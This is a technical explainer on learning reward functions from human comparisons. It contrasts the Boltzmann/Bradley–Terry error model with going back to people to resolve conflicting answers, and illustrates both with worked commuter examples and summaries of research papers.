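# Correcting Inconsistent Preferences or Assuming Boltzmann Error: Two Ways to Learn Rewards from Fallible People

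## How choices become a reward function, and what counts as an inconsistency

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error. A reward function gives a number to each step of the agent's behaviour, and the agent trains to make the total as large as possible. Because a good reward function is often hard to write down, researchers commonly infer one from people. They show someone two examples of behaviour, ask which is better, and look for a reward function that would explain the answers. People contradict themselves, so researchers usually assume that the mistakes are random and fit a statistical model that allows for them. The alternative is to look for answers that cannot all be right and take them back to the person who gave them.

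For some tasks, a designer can write the reward function without asking people what they prefer. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where one point for a won position, minus one for a lost position and zero for everything else captures what a player wants. There is no such simple rule for a household robot or a car in city traffic. The designer would have to decide how much every kind of outcome matters relative to every other, and leaving one out can do harm because the agent follows the rule as written. Van Roy illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then lost his food and his daughter because they turned to gold too.

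Language models have not removed the difficulty. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 a very detailed description of a goal and had it write the reward function. They then scored how closely that function's ranking of 500 sample runs matched the true function's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The score was 1.00 when the goal was simply to maximise the average speed of highway traffic, but 0.21 when it was to give insulin to a diabetic patient with the least risk to health. They also had Gemini answer comparison questions based on the same description and fitted a reward function to its answers, which raised the insulin score to 0.84. Comparisons did better in most of their tests, but not all.

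Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two reasons to use comparisons rather than scores or demonstrations. People find it hard to give consistent numbers for single actions, and they often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, someone who drives fast may still want a cautious robot chauffeur.

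### One commute, in numbers

Take a navigation system that has to learn which routes a commuter likes. A trajectory is a record of behaviour from start to finish, here one whole drive, or a segment of one. Reward features are the measurable quantities that the reward function can take into account. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, also use a car trip as their example, and turn aims such as avoiding traffic, avoiding tolls and driving smoothly into measurements of duration, cost and passenger satisfaction. Two features are enough here: minutes and dollars. Suppose the commuter's true reward function takes off 0.1 points for every minute on the road and 0.2 points for every dollar. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. (Many systems also discount later steps, which makes no difference to the argument.)

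| Trip | Minutes | Toll | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: motorway to work | 30 | $5 | −4 |
| B: main road to work | 50 | none | −5 |
| C: coast road to work | 60 | none | −6 |
| D: motorway to the next city | 60 | $5 | −7 |
| E: main road to the next city | 80 | none | −8 |

The system isn't given the two weights, 0.1 and 0.2. It learns about them through preference queries, in which a person chooses the better of two trajectories. With a chatbot, the trajectories are usually two answers to the same prompt. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models, Lambert gives the example of two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue, one about the scattering of sunlight and the other ending in "it's basically just physics".

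If the commuter's answers are exactly right, each one rules out some of the possible weights. Choosing A over B means that 20 minutes matter more than $5, so a dollar is worth less than four minutes. Refusing to pay $5 to save only five minutes means that a dollar is worth more than one minute. Every pair of weights between those limits fits both answers, and these pairs make up the feasible region. Shi and Knox describe each answer geometrically as a flat cut through the space of weights, with the true weights on one side of it.

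### The Boltzmann model

Real answers are not exactly right, and the standard way to allow for that is the Boltzmann model, which reward learning took over from older work on human choice. It gives the probability that a person picks option c from a set of options:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × r(c))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, which for a trajectory is its return. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each option's exponential by the sum over all options makes the probabilities add up to one. When the rationality coefficient β is 0, the person picks at random, and as β grows, the person gets closer to always picking the best option.

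With only two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the two returns, which differ by one point in the table. With β = 1 the commuter picks the motorway 73% of the time (1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73), and with β = 3, 95% of the time. Only the difference between the returns enters the formula, so adding ten points to every trip would change nothing. Doubling every return and halving β would change nothing either, which is why, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, β cannot be inferred from answers alone. Someone has to calibrate it against a known reward function. Most systems use one value of β for every person and question, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets it vary with how reliable each answer is likely to be.

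The formula assumes that people often make mistakes when two options are nearly equally good and rarely when one is far better. It also assumes that earlier mistakes do not affect later choices. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The random errors it describes average out with more data, but systematic errors, which recur in the same direction, do not.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

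The simplest kind of inconsistency is two different answers to the same question. The commuter prefers A to B on Monday and B to A on Thursday. In large datasets the two answers often come from different people, and then it is unclear whether anyone made a mistake. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the researchers on one summarisation project agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If they shared a ranking and disagreed only because of random error, with equal reliability on every pair, each researcher would have picked the better summary about 84% of the time. But the same 73% could come from careful researchers who wanted different things from a summary. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* stresses that preferences drift, so even a single person can change their answer without having been wrong.

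A cycle involves at least three options, as when the commuter picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No reward function can satisfy all three answers, because the return of A would have to be higher than itself. Cycles can still occur under the Boltzmann model. With the returns in the table and β = 1, someone who answers each of the three questions once will produce a cycle, in one direction or the other, about 13% of the time. With β = 3, it happens about once in 220 tries. So a cycle is weak evidence of anything if the person is unreliable, but worth investigating if the person is careful.

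The remaining kind is harder to see. Suppose the commuter picks A over B and E over D. No trip appears in both answers, so there is no cycle. Yet the first answer means that 20 minutes matter more than $5, and the second means that they matter less. No pair of weights on minutes and dollars can satisfy both, so the feasible region is empty. A conflict is a set of answers that no reward function of the allowed form can satisfy together. Cycles are conflicts too, but this conflict exists only because of the form allowed. If each minute beyond the fiftieth subtracted only 0.02 points, both answers would fit, because the motorway to work would save two points of time for a one-point toll, and the motorway to the next city would save only 0.4 points for the same toll. The commuter's choices may have been sensible and the list of features too crude to represent them.

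A longer list of features doesn't always help. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some orderings of trajectories fit no Markov reward function, which is one that depends only on the current step and not on the history before it. For example, on a journey with two legs, a traveller who dislikes switching between bus and train prefers bus–bus to bus–train, and train–train to train–bus. A reward function that ignores the first leg would have to rate the bus above the train on the second leg to satisfy the first preference, and below it to satisfy the second. It could satisfy both only if the description of the second leg recorded how the traveller had arrived. Abel and colleagues also gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward function where one exists and otherwise report that there is none.

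The cause of an inconsistency can't be identified from any of these patterns alone. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026), a paper on choices between lotteries, separates noise in weighing the options, misperception of the outcomes, and wrong answers. In the commuter's case, these might be a muddled trade-off, a 50 misread as a 30, and a click on the wrong button, any of which can produce the same conflict.

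### Average the answers, or go back and ask

Researchers who fit the Boltzmann model keep every answer and look for the reward function that makes all the answers together most likely. Conflicting answers help them estimate the size of the gap between two returns. If the commuter picks A over B three times out of four, the most likely gap is 1.1 points at β = 1. If the commuter picked A every time, those answers would set no upper limit on the gap. When the only data are three answers that form a cycle, one for each pair, the model fits best when all three options have equal returns.

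The fitted reward function does worse on the conflict between the two journeys. The most likely weights make 20 minutes worth exactly $5, so A and B get equal reward, as do D and E, although the commuter had a preference both times. If the commuter really cares less about delay on long drives, ten thousand more answers in the same proportions would give the same weights, with more confidence.

This approach needs many answers and a correct model of the errors in them. Many answers are often available. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, datasets range from tens of labels to millions, and on the summarisation project, throwing out low-confidence answers generally did not help. The error model is the weaker part. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that most methods assume people are noisy but unbiased, and that learning suffers badly when this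 is false. Van Roy describes a case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People compared short clips of play, and the fitting method assumed that they were judging only the reward earned within each clip. Such choices also tend to reflect the reward that a position is likely to lead to later. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, and more comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed this.

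The other approach treats a conflict between answers as a sign of a specific problem and asks the person about it. Van Roy imagines a better genie for King Midas, one that asks before doing much damage, "are you really sure? even food?" The commuter would see the two journeys side by side, with an explanation that one answer values 20 minutes at more than $5 and the other at less. Perhaps the commuter misread a toll and changes an answer. Perhaps the question was ambiguous, and "the next city" suggested a holiday to the commuter but a business meeting to the designer. Or the commuter may stand by both answers, in which case the reward function needs another feature. A designer who only fits a statistical model to the original answers cannot tell these cases apart.

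Software can find a conflict between preferences but usually can't determine who or what caused it. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav draws preferences as arrows between options and looks for the smallest set of changes that makes them consistent. In the cycle of three commutes, reversing any one arrow is enough. These three repairs are equally small, but each produces a different ranking, and the arrows don't show which ranking is right.

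This approach requires a person who can still be reached and can tell which answer was the mistake. A designer who has answered forty questions about their own system probably meets both conditions. An annotator paid by the batch to compare outputs usually cannot be asked again, and when answers come from a crowd, there may be no single person who made the mistake. An agent that has already trained on the mistaken answers also needs retraining after the correction. Until the answers are corrected, treating them as exact is more fragile than assuming Boltzmann error. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis, mainly of learning from demonstrations, in which methods that assumed a perfectly rational person tolerated no error in that assumption, while the Boltzmann model tolerated a considerable range.

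Some mistakes never produce conflicting answers. A commuter who overlooks the toll on every screen will answer consistently, and those answers will fit a reward function that gives money no weight, so neither approach will detect the mistake.

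## The standard practice: fitting a Boltzmann model to human comparisons

Most researchers fit people's comparisons with a formula that is much older than machine learning. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. They gave each item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item of strength 3 has a 75% chance of beating an item of strength 1. If each item's score is the logarithm of its strength, this is the same logistic formula that gave the commuter a 73% chance of picking the motorway.

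In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from his Choice Axiom, the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. If a commuter picks the motorway three times as often as the main road, that ratio must stay the same after a coast road opens. Choice probabilities that obey this rule have the Boltzmann form, for any number of options.

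The formula can also be derived from misperception, an idea Louis Thurstone put forward in the 1920s. A person perceives the value of each option with some error and picks the one that looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Ordinary bell-curve errors give a slightly different formula, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar. The exact shape of the curve therefore matters less than whether the person makes a fresh, independent error in every comparison.

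The formula entered reward learning mainly through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches an expert and infers the reward function behind their behaviour. Early algorithms, such as Ng and Russell's in 2000, assumed that the expert behaved optimally. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) cites Ramachandran and Amir (2007) and Ziebart and colleagues (2008) as examples of work that assumed a Boltzmann-rational expert instead. Under that assumption, a single mistake no longer rules out the reward function the expert was following.

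### The 2017 loss function

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the formula to train neural networks on video games and simulated robots without showing the agent the true reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of one- or two-second video clips. They could pick a clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, and the researchers dropped the pairs they declined. Meanwhile, the agent kept practising against the current estimate of the reward. The software looked for pairs on which several reward networks disagreed, sent those to the contractors, and refitted the networks to all the answers so far.

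The fitting step minimises this loss:

loss = −Σ [ μ(1) × log P(1 over 2) + μ(2) × log P(2 over 1) ]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. P is the Bradley–Terry probability, calculated from the total predicted reward of each clip. If the person picked clip 1, μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0. If the person called the clips equal, both are one half. The loss is small when the networks gave high probabilities to the person's answers. An answer with a predicted probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with 10% adds 2.3.

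Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9 × P + 0.05. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of making a mistake, which doesn't vanish when one clip is far better. The adjustment limits how much a wrong click can add to the loss. If the predicted gap between two clips is 10 points and the person picks the worse one, the original formula adds 10 to the loss, but the adjusted one adds only 3. They assumed the 10% rather than measuring it, and none of the six variations that the paper tested removed it.

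With 700 human answers per task, the method trained agents to perform nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning did on most of the eight simulated robotics tasks. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. On the Atari games, however, training on human answers often worked only about as well as training on 40% fewer answers from a program that always picked the better clip. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace of their work may explain the gap, but they did not measure the effect of each.

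### The same formula in 2026

The central formula has barely changed since. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents Bradley–Terry as the basis of the most common objective for training reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe: a language model reads the prompt and the answer and outputs one number at the end. For each comparison the loss is

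loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function. This version has no allowance for random answers, so an obvious mislabel can again add any amount to the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the procedure is logistic regression on reward differences, and that the model is useful "because it gives a simple loss", not because it captures everything that makes preferences vary.

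Companies use it in products too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of chatbots that play characters, used a Bradley–Terry model to guide reinforcement learning. For evaluation it added a second model, which takes both answers as input and predicts the winner directly. That model doesn't have to give each answer a separate score, so in principle it could represent a cycle of preferences.

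Some newer methods keep the formula but have no separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), an answer's reward is a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between the model's current probability of producing it and its probability when training began. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, show that DPO's loss comes from putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. Their survey also lists methods that don't keep the formula, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from answers individually labelled "good" or "bad" instead of from comparisons.

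A bigger departure is to have a language model judge answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The judge in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gets one point when its verdict matches the human label and zero otherwise. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge learns to reproduce the median credit that several stronger models gave for each criterion. Neither training signal assumes that people err more often when two answers are almost equally good.

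*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robotics paper, uses the Boltzmann model for both demonstrations and comparisons, but with a separate β for each feature in each question. If the robot asks a person to consider only how close a knife passes to people, it sets β to zero for every other feature when it interprets the answer.

### Demonstrations, corrections and the off switch

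The same formula can cover much more than comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost anything a person does to a robot as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. To interpret a behaviour, the researcher has to specify what else the person could have done and which robot trajectory each option stands for (the grounding). The Boltzmann model then gives the probability of each choice under any candidate reward function.

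For a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on the screen. For a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have shown. When someone pushes a robot arm off its path, the options are all the pushes the person might have given, and each push stands for the original path, smoothly bent to pass through the point where the push moves the arm. With an off switch, the person can press it, which stands for a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is, or leave it alone, which stands for the trajectory the robot was about to follow.

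Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and assigns equal probability to two reward functions. Under the first, crossing is worth two points more than stopping, and under the second, two points less. In a Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person with the first reward function would press the switch to stop the robot 12% of the time, and a person with the second would press it 88% of the time. If someone presses the switch, the robot should therefore assign 88% probability to the second reward function. If the person also gives a demonstration, the robot can multiply the probabilities of the press and the demonstration under each reward function, provided that the person's errors in the two are independent.

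The researcher may list the wrong options, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. For example, someone who switches off the robot because the phone is ringing isn't expressing a preference about rugs.

As β grows without limit, each choice becomes a strict constraint, like those that defined the feasible region for the commuter's weights. Treating answers as exact is therefore the extreme case of the Boltzmann model.

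### Where the exponential comes from

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for choosing this distribution over others. A perfectly rational person would always pick the option with the highest reward. Following Herbert Simon, the economist who argued that people settle for something good enough, Jeon and colleagues assume that the person falls short of the best option by some average amount ε:

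Σ P(c) × r(c) = max r(c) − ε

Many patterns of choice satisfy this equation. Suppose the three routes to work have returns of −4, −5 and −6, and the commuter loses half a point on average. The commuter might take the motorway half the time and the main road half the time, or the motorway three times out of four and the coast road otherwise. But choosing either pattern means assuming something without evidence, for example that the commuter never takes the coast road.

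To avoid such claims, Jeon and colleagues choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is:

H(P) = −Σ P(c) × log P(c)

They rely on a known theorem for the solution, but the calculation is short. It uses Lagrange multipliers, the usual method for finding a maximum under constraints. Attach a multiplier β to the equation for average reward, and another, λ, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(c) is zero:

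−log P(c) − 1 + β × r(c) + λ = 0

Solving for P(c) gives exp(λ − 1) × exp(β × r(c)). The first factor is the same for every option, so P(c) is proportional to exp(β × r(c)), which is the Boltzmann model. The shortfall ε determines β. For the commuter who loses half a point, β is about 0.83, and the commuter takes the three routes on roughly 62%, 27% and 12% of trips. As ε shrinks to zero, β goes to infinity. If the commuter loses a full point on average, as someone choosing at random would, β is zero. β is negative for anyone who does worse than random.

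The argument supports the exponential shape within one set of options, but not the usual practice of using the same β for every question. For example, someone whose average loss is 0.27 points on every question errs 27% of the time when two options differ by one point, which corresponds to β = 1. When the options differ by three points, the same person errs 9% of the time, but the model with β = 1 predicts 5%. The derivation also covers only a single choice. Treating errors as independent across choices is a further assumption, which is false for people who repeat their mistakes.

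### A cycle that random error cannot explain

Suppose the commuter answers each of the three questions about the routes to work ten times. A beats B 8 times, B beats C 8 times, and C beats A 6 times. Altogether A has 12 wins, B has 10 and C has 8.

At the best Bradley–Terry fit, the predicted number of wins for each option equals the actual number. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set B's score to zero. Because the win totals are evenly spaced, A's score is then s and C's is −s. A's predicted wins are 10 × σ(s) against B and 10 × σ(2s) against C. These must add up to A's actual total of 12, which gives s ≈ 0.27.

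| Comparison | Observed | Predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 57% |
| B over C | 80% | 57% |
| A over C | 40% | 63% |

The fit understates two strong preferences and gets the direction of the third wrong. The fitted scores depend only on the win totals, as Hamilton and colleagues explain. Another commuter who chose A over B, B over C and A over C, each six times out of ten, would also have 12, 10 and 8 wins and get exactly the same scores. A designer who looks only at the scores can't tell this mildly consistent commuter from the one whose preferences form a cycle.

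There is a direct test for this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds for one pair are

P(A over B) / P(B over A) = exp(β × (R(A) − R(B)))

Multiply this by the same expressions for B against C and for C against A. The returns in the exponent cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the product of the three odds is one. In other words, the product of the probabilities around the cycle must be the same in both directions:

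P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)

For the commuter, the left side is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.384 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.016. Random errors in the Boltzmann model produce cycles equally often in each direction, but here one direction is 24 times as likely as the other. Changing β can't fix this mismatch, because β cancels along with the returns.

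With only ten answers per pair, some of this could be luck. If the model were correct, results at least as unlikely as this one would occur about 2.5% of the time among those with the same win totals. With a hundred answers per pair in the same proportions, luck would no longer be a serious explanation.

The test also catches inconsistencies that don't form a cycle. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the odds are four to one in each case, so A should beat C at odds of sixteen to one, or 94% of the time. Someone who picks A over C only 60% of the time fails the test, even though they still pick A more often than C.

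One possible cause, according to Raheja and Pochhi, is that different attributes dominate different comparisons. The commuter may have compared A with B and B with C by time, but noticed the toll when comparing C with A. Pooled answers from people who want different things can also fail the test, even if each person follows the model. The test needs repeated answers to the same questions, so a system that always asks about new clips can't use it.

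### Why researchers keep the model

The Boltzmann model is standard partly because it is convenient to fit. The log-likelihood is strictly concave in the Bradley–Terry scores, so it has a single peak, and a procedure that keeps moving uphill will find the best fit. The same simple loss can be used to train a neural network, but without that guarantee.

A deeper reason is that how often people err, as in the commuter's mixed answers about A and B, carries information about how strongly they prefer one option to another. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if β is known, unlimited comparisons with Boltzmann errors between segments of any length determine the reward of every possible step exactly. Comparisons without any errors reveal only the order of preference, which is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. For example, if the commuter prefers A to B and B to C, the choice between B for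 certain and an even chance of A or C depends on how much more the commuter likes A than B, and B than C.

Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends very heavily on the exact form of the errors. If a commuter gives mixed answers because a map is hard to read, the model will assign the two routes nearly equal values.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, went further, showing that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward function than rational behaviour. In the simplest case, a choice between two actions, the frequency of Boltzmann errors reveals how much the actions differ in reward, whereas perfectly rational choices reveal only which is better. They also simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness and optimism, in small random environments. The learner knew how each simulated person made decisions. For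 seven of the eight kinds, at some degree of irrationality, the learner inferred the reward function better than it did from a rational person.

In a simulation of merging into traffic, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four candidate reward functions. A learner who watched this driver gained only 0.3% of the information needed to tell the reward functions apart. The learner gained about half of the information needed from a driver who planned three steps ahead and went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough.

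These gains depend on having the right model of the person. When Chan and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases, a learner that assumed Boltzmann errors sometimes did worse than one that ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person might walk to a small reward nearby without considering a larger one further away, and the learner would wrongly conclude that the larger reward can't be worth much more. A model of the right bias often did much better than the Boltzmann model, even when it got the degree of bias wrong. All of this evidence comes from simulated people, because the experiment requires knowing the true reward function and the exact bias.

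### Setting β wrong

Christiano and colleagues left β out of their formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. This does little harm when a neural network's rewards have no fixed scale, because the network can learn larger or smaller rewards to compensate. The value of β matters more when something limits the scale, such as a fixed list of candidate reward functions, or when the system combines kinds of feedback that people give with different reliability.

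*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compared three learners using simulated people in small grid worlds and 1,000 candidate reward functions. One learner fixed β at 1, one was given the true value, and one estimated it in a calibration phase from feedback about known reward functions. The calibrated learner did about as well as the one given the true value. Its advantage over the learner with β fixed at 1 was largest when the simulated people were very unreliable.

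Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the commuter mistakenly picks B over A once, though A is better by one point. Under the true reward function, the probability of that answer is 27% if β = 1, 5% if β = 3, and less than 0.005% if β = 10. A learner that assumes β = 10 would nearly rule out the true reward function after this single mistake. If β is too low, the learner mostly just stays uncertain for longer.

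Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing β too low rather than too high. The simulations support this advice better than their proof does. The proof is meant to show that if the person never errs, the true reward function is a best fit whatever β the learner assumes. But it drops the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the result is false in general. A reward function that ranks the options correctly but exaggerates the gaps between them fits error-free answers better than the true one does.

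The best kind of feedback to ask for also depends on β. Jeon and colleagues found in experiments that demonstrations were the most informative kind early on, and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative from the start if the person was unreliable enough. A comparison can leave out the many uninformative trajectories that a person could choose when giving a demonstration.

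Ghosal and colleagues also tried fitting β to seven real people. The fitted value helped with demonstrations, which participants gave through deliberately slippery controls, but made little difference to comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. The sample was very small, and the calibration required participants to pursue an assigned reward function, which the researchers concede may be difficult in other settings.

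Fitting β can also help when the errors are not Boltzmann errors. It improved the results for simulated people who were short-sighted and for those who judged an experience by its most intense moment, though often not to the level of a learner given the correct model of the bias. Chan and colleagues' learner assumed β = 10 for everyone, so it was probably overconfident, which may account for part of the harm they found. But the fitted β did no better than the default for simulated optimists, who overrate the chance of good outcomes. Optimists err in the same direction every time, so a lower β only makes the learner less confident in the wrong conclusion.

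## Human play in Overcooked: mistakes that repeat

Researchers can rarely check an error model against real people, because they don't know the true reward function. The video game Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver soup in a shared kitchen, avoids this problem because the game sets the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) used it in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* to test how well the Boltzmann model predicts people.

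The data came from an earlier study in which Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing with each other in three kitchens. Each game lasted about three minutes, or 1,200 time steps. At every step a player moves in one of four directions, interacts with an object, or stays put. Each model predicted a player's next action, and scored well if it gave a high probability to what the player did.

| Model | What it learned from | Prediction of players' actions |
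|---|---|---|
| Optimal player | the reward | no better than chance |
| Boltzmann model (β = 10) | the reward | no better than chance |
| Imitation | recordings of other games | best, or close to it |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | the reward, and the player's earlier moves in the same game | nearly as good as imitation |

The second row makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it should, because most of the recorded actions were "stay". The game runs at nearly seven steps a second, so anyone who pauses to think produces a long run of "stay" actions, which a model of someone pursuing reward is unlikely to predict. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, the Boltzmann model predicted better, though still not as well as imitation or their own model.

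Players repeated some of the remaining errors. In each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan show a player who reached the same situation several times in a game and took the same poor action each time. The Boltzmann model kept predicting something else because it treats each mistake as independent of the last.

### Choosing a habit instead of an action

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative keeps the Boltzmann formula but applies it to policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation, so it describes a person's habits as a whole. The model assumes that a person settles on policy π with probability

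P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where J(π) is the return that the policy earns on average. People are more likely to have good habits than bad ones, but whatever habit they have, they keep it.

Suppose the commuter has one of three habits, and β = 1 multiplies the average return per trip (Laidlaw and Dragan use the discounted total). The system observes the commuter taking the main road four days in a row, although the motorway is better by one point.

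| Habit | Average return | Probability at the start | After four days on the main road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the motorway | −4 | 51% | 0% |
| Toss a coin every morning | −4.5 | 31% | 9% |
| Always the main road | −5 | 19% | 91% |

The policy model now assigns a 95% chance to the commuter taking the main road on day five. The ordinary Boltzmann model assigns 27%, the same as on day one. It assigns a 0.5% chance to four main-road days in a row, compared with 21% under the policy model. In the policy model, one choice of habit affects all four days, so the mistakes are correlated.

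This matters when the reward is unknown. Suppose a learner is trying to work out which is better by one point, the motorway or the main road. Under the ordinary model, the four trips give odds of 55 to 1 for the main road, because each trip counts as fresh evidence. Under the policy model, the odds are only 2.6 to 1, and a hundred more identical trips would barely raise them. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward learning for reasons like this, but they did not test it.

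A real game has far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan instead used two neural networks, both trained without recordings of people. The first takes the state of the game and 1,000 random numbers, so that each draw of numbers produces a different policy. They trained it to produce policies that earned a high return but also differed from one another. They then simulated games with 50,000 of these policies and trained the second network to predict each next move from the earlier ones.

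The researchers also tested whether players' earlier moves were enough to predict their later ones without the reward. A version that ignored the reward predicted poorly when "stay" actions were excluded. With them included, it seemed to do about as well as imitation, but only because it kept predicting "stay". Knowing the goal therefore helps predict what players will do, even when they pursue it badly.

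Robot partners trained with the model also did better alongside a simulated human than partners trained with the Boltzmann model. But letting the partner remember the human's moves made little difference, so this experiment doesn't show that adapting to one player's habits helps. The results show that people repeat mistakes when choosing actions in Overcooked, but not how often they would do so when comparing trajectories to answer preference queries.

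### What a wrong error model does to the reward

A model can predict behaviour badly and still rank the options correctly. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore overstate their case when they argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't recover the right reward from behaviour. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how large an error in the reward a given error in the model of the person can cause.

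They measure the model's error, D, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average extra log-loss from predicting a person's choices with the model, given the true reward weights, instead of with the person's actual probabilities. With unlimited data, their bound is

(distance between learned and true weights)² ≤ 2D / c

where c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. The reasoning is short in this case. With the true weights, the model's loss is D above the lowest that any model could achieve. The fitted weights can't go below that minimum, so they improve on the true weights by at most D. But weights at a given distance from the best fit have a loss that is higher by at least c/2 times the distance squared. The distance squared is therefore at most 2D/c.

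Suppose the motorway is better by one point and the learner assumes β = 1, so it predicts that the commuter will choose the motorway 73% of the time. A confusing map lowers the actual rate to 60%. Then D is only 0.04, but the learner infers a gap of 0.41 points, an error of 0.59. If the learner considers gaps between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2 and the bound allows an error of up to 0.64.

The bound requires c to be above zero, a condition that Hong and colleagues call strong log-concavity. They acknowledge that this condition fails in some simple cases, such as a small grid where moving up is the best choice when a certain reward is low or high, but not in between. The bound is also weak when c is tiny, as it would be if someone behaved almost identically under different reward functions.

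Hong and colleagues proved that without this condition, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can produce a very large error in the learned reward, at least when actions are continuous. Their proof constructs a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset. They reasonably consider such a person unlikely.

Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from how people steered. Players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human. As they moved the learner's model of the player from near-perfect play towards this network, the learner's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily.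 This is encouraging, but the reward had only one unknown number, and the most accurate model was a copy of the network whose behaviour the learner was interpreting.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Their counterexample has three places, which could be home, a café and work. A commuter can drive straight to work, which earns 0 points, or go to the café first. Suppose going to the café earns 1 point and driving on to work earns 0. The commuter multiplies rewards on the second leg by a discount factor of 0.9, but the learner wrongly assumes 0.95.

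| Reward function | Home to café | Café to work | Value of the café route at 0.95 | Value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternative | −94 | 100 | 1 | −4 |

Under the learner's assumption, both reward functions explain the commuter's behaviour equally well, because −94 + 0.95 × 100 = 1, so watching more trips won't distinguish them. But at the commuter's real discount factor, skipping the café is better under the alternative reward function. A smaller error in the discount factor doesn't remove the problem. If the learner assumed 0.91, reversing the preference would take a reward of more than 100 points on the second leg, instead of more than 20.

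Skalse and Abate proved that in any environment where actions make a difference, an error in the discount factor, however small, can put the learned reward function at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when the rankings are opposite, and 0.5 is typical of two unrelated reward functions. A slightly wrong belief about the results of actions can do as much damage. A wrong β does no damage in their analysis, because it changes only the scale of the reward.

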